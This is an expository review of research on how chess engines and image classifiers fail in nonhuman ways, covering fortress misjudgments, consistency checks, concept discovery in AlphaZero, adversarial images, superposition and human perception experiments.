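In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) give some informal evidence that the amount of material matters. They tried variations of the position on a web version of the engine Stockfish, which ran below full strength. Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. It was also right when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, but wrong after they added a fourth pawn that could not move. A person who saw why the position was locked would ignore the extra material.

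AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, failed in a less orderly way. Before any search, its network rated White's moves in the Penrose position as winning, but after searching a million simulated lines, the program rated them as losing. A program that counted pieces would never have favoured White, so the network's first estimate looks more like a guess about an unfamiliar input than a piece count.

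A wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a bad move. According to Datta's *In practical play, engines often fail to evaluate fortress positions*, an engine defending the Penrose position will find the right moves and draw while rating its own side as lost. The blind spot does more harm when the engine has the extra pieces and takes too many risks playing for a win. Zahavy and colleagues describe how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of 2008, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until it overreached.

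People fall for fortresses too. In a 1970 game between A. Petrosian and Hazai, one of Zahavy and colleagues' puzzles, Hazai was losing and offered his queen to lock the position. The trap worked, although Petrosian could have won by playing elsewhere.

### Practice and a more varied team

Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions of this kind, mostly locked draws, and had AlphaZero predict the results. They then trained a version using less compute, starting half of its practice games from puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. Its success rate on the 53 positions rose from 3.64% to 96.23%. The network could evidently learn the right evaluations but had lacked experience with such positions.

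How well AlphaZero did on new positions depended on which ones Zahavy and colleagues held back from practice. When AlphaZero practised on 36 positions chosen at random, it got 15 of the other 17 right. When the 17 test positions were Penrose's position and its variations, it got only 2 right, although the 36 practice positions included many other locked draws. AlphaZero seems to have learned something narrower than the idea that nothing can get through a locked position. A person who understood one fortress would probably do better on another, but Zahavy and colleagues did not test people.

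They mainly proposed making the training experience more varied. They trained a team of ten players inside one network, which received the player's number as part of its input. One player's only goal was to win. The other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from their teammates, so they encountered different positions. Together the ten played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

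On each puzzle every player searched separately, and a rule then picked one of them. It took the players whose estimates were close to the most optimistic one and chose the least optimistic of these. For comparison, the researchers also counted how often at least one player was right. With 100 million simulated lines per position, the success rates were:

| Puzzles | AlphaZero | Team member trained only to win | Team, using the rule | Team, at least one right | Stockfish 15 |
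|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose and other locked positions (53) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Puzzles chosen to trick engines (15) | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Hard puzzles from computer-chess enthusiasts (200) | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Hard puzzles from the site Lichess (560) | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

AlphaZero's score on the locked positions is much higher here than at the start of the practice experiment, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared.

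The team solved more puzzles, but on the 53 locked positions, using the rule added only about two solutions. The member trained only to win did just as well alone. Variety helped more on the enthusiasts' puzzles, where the players often found different answers and the rule could choose between them. Broader experience reduced the failures, which gives the unfamiliar-input reading some support, but there were still nearly half of the locked positions that none of the ten players solved.

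### Equivalent positions with different evaluations

The correct evaluation of a fortress is known, but for most positions nobody can check whether a superhuman engine's evaluation is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023) got around this by comparing evaluations that ought to agree. If an engine gives two equivalent positions very different values, at least one must be wrong.

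They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, which rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Three of the checks used positions from a database of real games. The fourth rotated the board, so they generated positions without pawns, which move in only one direction and would have made the rotated position different. The table gives the share of cases in which Leela's evaluation changed by more than each amount.

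| Change that should not matter | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Giving each player the other's position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

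Large failures were rare, but some would have decided a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Fluri and colleagues played that move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

Failures were most common on the boards without pawns. Such boards are rare in real games, so this fits the unfamiliar-input explanation. But the check on these boards also had more chances to find a failure, because it took the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections. Leela also made some serious errors on positions from real games, so unfamiliar kinds of position can't be the whole explanation.

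Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a program that evolved boards to make Leela inconsistent, they found up to nine times as many of the larger failures. Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search, also failed some checks of every type.

People might also be inconsistent if they had to evaluate a rotated board at a glance, though the study did not test them. But a player who learns that two boards are equivalent can correct one of their evaluations, whereas Leela evaluates each board separately.

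The method depends on the positions being equivalent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies a similar test to language models by swapping the left and right sides of the board. In 349 of its 500 pairs, the original position still allowed castling, a special move of the king and a rook, but the reflected position did not. Those pairs were only approximately equivalent, so a small difference between the answers isn't necessarily a mistake.

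Engines have improved since these experiments. Stockfish's team reports that Stockfish 18, released on 31 January 2026 (Computer Chess Index, 2026), evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", partly because the engine now adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search. The team's announcement gives no figures for fortresses. Earlier, Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, solved only about one more of Zahavy and colleagues' 53 positions than Stockfish 15 did.

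### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) call the later layers of another chess network "alien". They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but usually with only 50% to 65% accuracy in a late one. This shows only that human concepts are harder to detect there, perhaps because the late layers keep just what the network needs to choose a move.

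Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v, most of them zero, for which

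v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the activity were just three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) on the rejected one. The list (0, 1, 0) gives 5 and 1, so it picks out something that the preferred line has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things that the preferred line avoids. One of the layers they searched has 16,384 numbers.

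Many of the resulting lists stood for known ideas or fitted only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For the first, they found other positions that fitted each candidate concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept's positions should improve its play more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

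The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from an equal number of patterns of either kind:

novelty = (error using patterns from human games) − (error using patterns from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive no matter how many patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

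The novelty score measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, but people may understand ideas that rarely appear in their games. Asking some of the world's best players was the better test of whether a concept was new to people.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but with no names or explanations for the concepts, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Three of their scores rose from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth rose from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the examples and 47% afterwards. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

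In one puzzle from the first round, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. AlphaZero can later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and get the better position. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

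Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas in chess, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmasters. One called a similar plan "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between sides of the board. On this account, its concepts differ from human ones but combine familiar ideas.

The study is evidence that AlphaZero has some concepts that were unfamiliar to people, and that people can learn them from good examples, even without an explanation in words. So a concept can be nonhuman, in the sense that people did not have it, and still be learnable by people.

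The evidence is fairly thin. The study had only four participants, and the paper's main text describes no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, although players at this level do that anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help to settle the question. Matching AlphaZero's moves also doesn't prove that the grandmasters learned its concept. For example, two ways of counting liberties in Go agree on almost every position but differ on rings, and a few puzzles per concept could easily miss a difference like that.

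The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn, so we can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts would be too difficult for a human to learn. Most of the discarded 97.6% may have been useless rather than too difficult. Chess is also an unusually good subject for this kind of teaching, with fixed rules, short examples and a much stronger player to supply the answers.

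The alien reading lacks evidence connecting these successes to the engines' failures. Schut and colleagues did not examine whether any of the concepts they found also leads AlphaZero to misjudge positions such as fortresses.

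## Altered images and the features networks use

Nobody has connected what chess engines do well to what they get wrong, but an experiment has done so for image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs to fool one network, labeled each photograph with that network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on them. The new network could then correctly recognize many unaltered photographs. This is the best-known evidence that strange failures come from real features that people don't notice. To judge it, we need to know how a change too small to see can affect a network.

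### How tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Each image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from −1 for black to 1 for white, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. One photograph of a dog gives a total of −2.

An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.007, which is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. Pixels with a positive weight get brighter and those with a negative weight get darker. Each pixel raises the score by only 0.00035, but they all push the same way:

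10,000 × 0.007 × 0.05 = 3.5

The score rises from −2 to 1.5, and the classifier answers "cat".

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a change of this size on the panda. In general, the score can move by εmn, where ε is the largest change to any pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With the same weights, the score for a 100-pixel image would rise by only 0.035. The direction of each change matters just as much. If the 10,000 pixels got brighter or darker at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would also typically move by about 0.035.

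Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a classifier of the same simple type that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of normal digits and 99% of altered ones. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. This sort of failure doesn't require alien concepts, since a model with one weight per pixel has hardly any concepts.

Deep networks are more complicated than a single sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same explanation to hold, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that their output is far from linear even close to an image, and less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. So the sum shows how small changes can have a large effect, but it describes real networks only roughly. It also doesn't explain why training makes a network sensitive to those particular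 patterns of pixels.

Adversarial training partly remedies the problem by also training a network on altered images with the correct labels. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks, this cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more.

### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any calculation that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

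the average of y × f(x) over normal images x is above zero

which means that its value tends to agree with the label. The feature is robust if it stays useful even after an attacker has made the most damaging small change allowed to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on normal images but fails this test. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so it has no reason to prefer robust features.

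The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained a normal network, then picked a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that anyone would call a dog might now be labeled "frog". They then trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

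In one version they picked the target class at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might be assigned the class "frog". The fixed rule is the harder test because what people can see in the images is consistently misleading. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call every normal dog a frog.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives accuracy on normal photographs, including results from a second collection, Restricted ImageNet.

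| The network trained on | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal images | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The alterations that made the first network classify a dog as a frog seem to include something that photographs of frogs also contain. If they had only exploited quirks of that network, the new one should have learned nothing from them about real frogs.

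This supports the alien reading, because the same features seem to produce the failures and the successes. It also counts against the unfamiliar-input reading, because the network learned these features from many ordinary photographs. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts the label equally well.

Shared features of this kind would also explain transfer. When the researchers trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, the designs that learned the most from them also tended to be the ones the original attack fooled most often.

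Unfamiliar inputs could still explain these errors. In normal photographs, a dog's shape and the faint pattern that goes with dogs always occur together. An image with a dog's shape and a frog's faint pattern is unlike anything in the training data, and nothing in training settled which cue should determine the label, though a person would usually go by the shape.

### What the new network really learned

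The altered images may contain traces of ordinary, visible features. Pushing an image towards "cat" might make it look very slightly more like a cat. When the labels are random, the original content of the images doesn't predict the label, so even a weak trace could teach the new network something. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule images. Ordinary features therefore explain part of the random-target result, while the fixed-rule result seems more reliable.

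Even under the fixed rule, networks still use the features people see. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the fixed-rule experiment with two ways of limiting the size of the change. With a limit on each pixel, the new network gave normal photographs the correct label 23.7% of the time and the label that training had paired with their visible content 40.4% of the time. With a limit on the total change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The hidden features are therefore useful, but whether they outweigh the visible ones depends on the details of the attack.

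A different objection is that a network can learn from another network's mistakes even when the images are unaltered. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly and used it to label 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Wallace kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone labeled 49.7% of normal photographs correctly. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels carried information about the first network.

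In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply to several critics together. They agree that information passes from one network to the other but say that this is their own point, because only useful features could help the new network. For example, the first network might label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs. A new network that learns from this error picks up the same association, which often works.

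That seems right, but people can see some useful features too, such as a green background. Learning from wrong labels is evidence of useful features, but only the result with the fixed rule suggests that people overlook some of them, because that rule makes the visible content point away from the correct answer.

### Features and quirks

Nakkiran's main result was that some altered images exploit quirks of a single network. The attack used eleven networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. It searched for changes that made one network choose the target class while the other ten still gave the right answer. These images fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Images from a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the quirk-based images under the fixed rule got 2.5%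 of normal photographs right, so the alterations that didn't transfer also lacked features useful for classifying normal photographs.

Nakkiran also built a task that should have had no hidden features to exploit. Each image was all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. A good classifier could have withstood changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a network that had memorized almost all the labels failed on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping the training before the network had fitted the wrong labels avoided the problem.

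Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they meant only to show that removing quirks would not be enough, not to rule quirks out.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of failure is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and checked how much each alteration changed the copies' average answer. A score of 1 means the alteration changed that answer as much as a real image of the target class would, and a score near 0 means it affected only the attacked network. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 3/255 of the brightness range, 39.6% of the successful alterations scored below 0.1. At 5/255 the share was 14.5%, and at 8/255 it was 0.2%.

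The least visible changes, which seem the most uncanny, are therefore the most likely to be quirks. Quirks are also fragile. After small random flips, crops, rotations or colour changes, the network again correctly classified about 86% of the images designed to exploit quirks, whereas images from a standard attack kept their false label 95% of the time.

The copies had the same design and training, so the score can't show whether a shared feature comes from the photographs or the training method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied the training method, much as Buckner recommends for telling real features from artefacts. They made one set of images with mostly robust features and another with mostly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set, either with labels or by one of three label-free methods, which teach a network to match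 different views of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise.

Li and colleagues compared each method's accuracy with what it achieved on normal CIFAR-10 images. In the worst case, the robust images gave 79% of the normal accuracy and the non-robust images gave 31%. They call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which help under one kind of training but largely fail under others.

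This weakens the idea that networks have discovered facts about frogs that any nonhuman observer would notice. The features could still be real, though, because a faint pattern could predict the label well and still be of little use for filling in a missing patch.

### When features share space

The alterations may also work without any strange features, if a network stores familiar ones in a way that lets them interfere with one another. A network represents each image internally as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is its number of dimensions. Networks often have fewer dimensions than features. The standard classifier ResNet-18, for example, uses a list of 512 numbers to sort images into 1,000 classes. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

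Suppose a network has two dimensions and four features, each with its own direction:

cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), wheel = (−0.6, 0.8), leaf = (−0.8, 0.6)

It judges how cat-like an image is from the first number and how dog-like it is from the second. A photograph of a cat gives (1.0, 0.8), so the answer is "cat". An attacker now adds a faint trace of wheel and a faint trace of leaf, each with strength 0.1. The wheel adds (−0.06, 0.08) and the leaf adds (−0.08, 0.06), which gives

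(1.0, 0.8) + (−0.06, 0.08) + (−0.08, 0.06) = (0.86, 0.94)

The answer is now "dog", although the attacker never touched the cat or dog features. With four dimensions, each feature could have had its own number, and the traces of wheel and leaf would not have changed the answer.

This arrangement works well on normal images because few features are present at once and the network can learn to ignore slight interference. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once, chosen so that their effects add up, as the pixels' effects did in the simple classifier.

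Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small models trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The models packed in more features when the features were rarer in the data. Packing in more features generally made the models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, though vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the models pack in fewer features.

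There is no way yet to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition in ResNet18, not whether superposition affects robustness. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a network's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests less superposition but doesn't measure it directly. In the last group of layers, normal images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features, and strongly attacked images activated 351. A simpler, one-step attack activated 128, so not every attack greatly increases the number of active features.

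In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) predicted attacks from the directions of a network's features. Each input in their artificial task contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence, so they could check that an attack had not changed the right answer. The best attacks they calculated were very similar to those found by a standard search, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would mean the same direction). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

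The same task also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently when the inputs varied independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations in the data, the networks were forced into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks pack their features in a similar way, even if the networks don't share features that people cannot see.

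The evidence from realistic classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the answer, and predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. An attack that changed the answer from truck to car, for instance, also raised the image's score for ship and lowered its score for horse. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of normal images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause the vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

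If superposition is the main cause of these failures, that supports the unfamiliar-input reading more than the alien one. The features could be as ordinary as wheels and leaves, and the network would fail because the altered images combine them in ways natural images never do. But adding a few missing examples wouldn't fix this, because an attacker could choose from so many other combinations. The network also uses superposition to process normal images, so someone who favors the alien reading could still call its procedure nonhuman.

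Superposition might even explain the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain mixtures of useful features, which a new network can learn from. They did not test this, and Ilyas and colleagues' explanation fits the same result. Both explanations could be partly right.

### Images that only one network recognizes

An adversarial image looks like the original to people, but a network processes it differently. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite case in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Model metamers are images that a network processes almost exactly as it does a particular natural image, although they may look nothing like it to people.

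To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activity at one stage while it processed a photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Since later stages depend only on that activity, the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

People could usually recognize metamers that matched the original photograph at an early stage of a network, and these metamers closely resembled the photograph. For late stages, people did little better than chance with all ten standard networks tested, and many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and two speech-recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize,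 but never as easy as natural images.

A network can therefore reach the right answer while ignoring differences that are obvious to people. This is good evidence of nonhuman processing, because the network uses the matching activity to classify the natural photograph. It is less surprising that the metamers look like noise, because the search started from noise and didn't favour natural-looking images, just as the usual search for prompts doesn't favour readable ones. Adding a preference for smooth images made one network's metamers more recognizable, but still much less recognizable than natural images.

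Other networks generally gave the wrong label too when Feather and colleagues showed them late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across many networks and stages, the metamers that people had trouble recognizing were largely the ones that other networks often mislabeled.

Each network seems to ignore differences that both people and other networks pick up, which complicates the idea that AI systems share one alien way of seeing. If they did, a metamer made for one network should usually work for the others, and only people should fail to recognize it. The metamers are also very unfamiliar images for any network other than the one they were made for, which may partly explain why other networks fail to recognize them.

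Transfer is compatible with this result, although it seems to point the other way because images that exploit one network's accidental quirks should not fool the others. Networks may respond to many of the same features and still differ in what they ignore. Experiments by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues also show that some adversarial images don't transfer at all.

People might also have individual blind spots of this kind. Nobody can make metamers for a particular person, because that would require detailed access to the person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable, since adversarial training and some design changes reduced them in networks. This shows that a recognition system can have fewer blind spots, but it doesn't show how many a person has.

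## Adversarial images tested on people and monkeys

Researchers can test whether brains have similar weaknesses by showing people the images that fool networks, and by recording from monkeys' neurons while the animals look at altered photographs. If unfamiliarity fully explains the networks' failures, people should make similar mistakes when conditions are equally hard for them. Experiments have found several similar effects in people, most of them much weaker than in networks.

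### A glimpse of an altered photograph

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. The viewers then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", so guessing would be right half the time. The adversarial alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, enough to notice on a screen.

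The researchers could not attack the viewers' brains directly, so they searched for image changes that fooled ten networks at once and hoped the same changes would fool people. They also gave each network a filter that blurs an image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. As a control, they turned each pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upright patterns fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones had almost no effect on them.

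People made more errors with the upright patterns. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points over the control, apparently using the same data.

In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". For all three pairs of animals or vegetables, they chose the intended label more than 50% of the time. Noise that merely spoiled the picture would not have pushed them towards one particular wrong answer, so the changes must have carried some information that people could use.

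Viewers with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's many feedback connections, which these networks lack, may correct the error when given more time. They also suggest that unhurried people may instead be just as vulnerable, but to different changes to the image, which an attack designed on such networks would not find.

When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright patterns and 8.9% with the control. They concede that the large changes may simply have covered up useful parts of some photographs, which may also explain part of the effect.

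### Guessing the machine's label

Networks also give confident labels to images that look like nothing in particular. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given such an image. Each experiment had 200 participants, except one with 400, and no time limit. In the first experiment, people picked the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time.

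The later experiments used more labels and other kinds of image. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was high. With 48 labels, 88% of people beat chance when they guessed the machine's answer, and 90% did when they said what they thought the image was.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that this measure says little about how much people and machines agree. A person who guesses at random on 48 images with 48 labels should match the machine once on average. The method counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. Blindfolded people would get exactly one match 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time, so the method would report that about 45% of them agreed with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the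 average agreement instead:

| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that a network labels as objects | machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same patterns | machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same patterns | 48 labels, saying what the image is | 10.0% | 2.1% |
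| Images like television static | which of eight images fits a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with up to 14% of pixels altered | nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with about 2% of pixels altered, in a corner | machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture, seen from three angles | machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

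Overall agreement was above chance in every test, but when people chose from 48 labels, each matched the machine on only about five of the 48 images on average. On 21 of the images, agreement was no better than chance. A few of the others were hardly nonsense, such as the image labeled "chainlink fence," which looked like one.

In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the patterns, with four possible labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the image, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For instance, a network choosing among 1,000 labels was more than 99% confident that a glowing orange curve was a volcano. People chose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which can contain such a curve. They could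 apparently narrow the image down to a group of plausible objects, but could not pick out the network's answer from that group.

The choice of image mattered just as much. Agreement between people and the network fell below chance when the researchers replaced each pattern with a less convincing one that the network labelled just as confidently. They also generated new static-like images and asked people which of three matched a label. People answered at chance overall and did not reliably beat chance on any single image. Even with images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed, people did slightly worse than chance when the wrong labels were plausible.

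These results favour the view that the failures reveal alien cognition, because several networks share a way of labelling the images and people label them differently. But the task accounts for some of the strangeness. Zhou and Firestone observe that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas these networks have to choose a label and can't make that distinction. A network that calls an orange curve a volcano may only be picking the best label available, but that doesn't explain why it is 99% confident in "volcano" when "lighter" would fit equally well.

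Zhou and Firestone also suggest that people may miss the faintest changes because of limits in their eyes, not because they have different concepts. The change to the panda image, for example, is often too small to alter any pixel as a monitor displays it. Buckner asks whether people who could recognize such features would use them to sort objects. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main explanation, since networks also fail on objects with unusual colours or poses, which people see well.

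### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of nearly identical images. A pair might show the same omelette twice, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which omelette looked more like a cat or, at other times, more like a truck.

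With changes of 2 levels, people chose the intended image on 52% of trials, against 50% for chance. A network that the researchers had not used to design the changes chose it on 85.3%. If the changes determined some choices and the rest were random, they would have determined 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's.

The effect on people is tiny, but several findings suggest it is real. It grew with the size of the change and appeared for every target category. People also gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on the question, so they weren't just choosing the more distorted image. Two similar experiments, with 389 and 396 people, found averages of roughly 53% to 57% across all sizes of change.

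People made few errors when classifying a single altered image, even with changes of 16 levels, so these results don't mean that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, some features that seem inhuman in networks also faintly influence people. However, people may be responding only to the more ordinary part of each alteration. In a further experiment with 396 people, participants preferred alterations made with a transformer to those made with a convolutional network, and the transformer's alterations followed the edges of objects more closely. Edges are an obvious cue for people, so the result doesn't show that people pick up everything the networks use.

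### Better guides to human vision

The attacks described so far came mostly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that attacks made with adversarially trained networks affected people far more. Their 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories, so chance was about 11%.

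They measured the size of an alteration as

size = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

where each d is the change to one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is 150,528. By this measure, two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. The largest alterations in the main comparison had a size of 30. Spread evenly, that would be about 20 of 255 brightness levels for every value. Random changes of this size don't usually stop people from recognizing an object.

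Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people either. But when the researchers used the best adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same size limit, had no such effect. The results were much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so they were not limited to quick glimpses.

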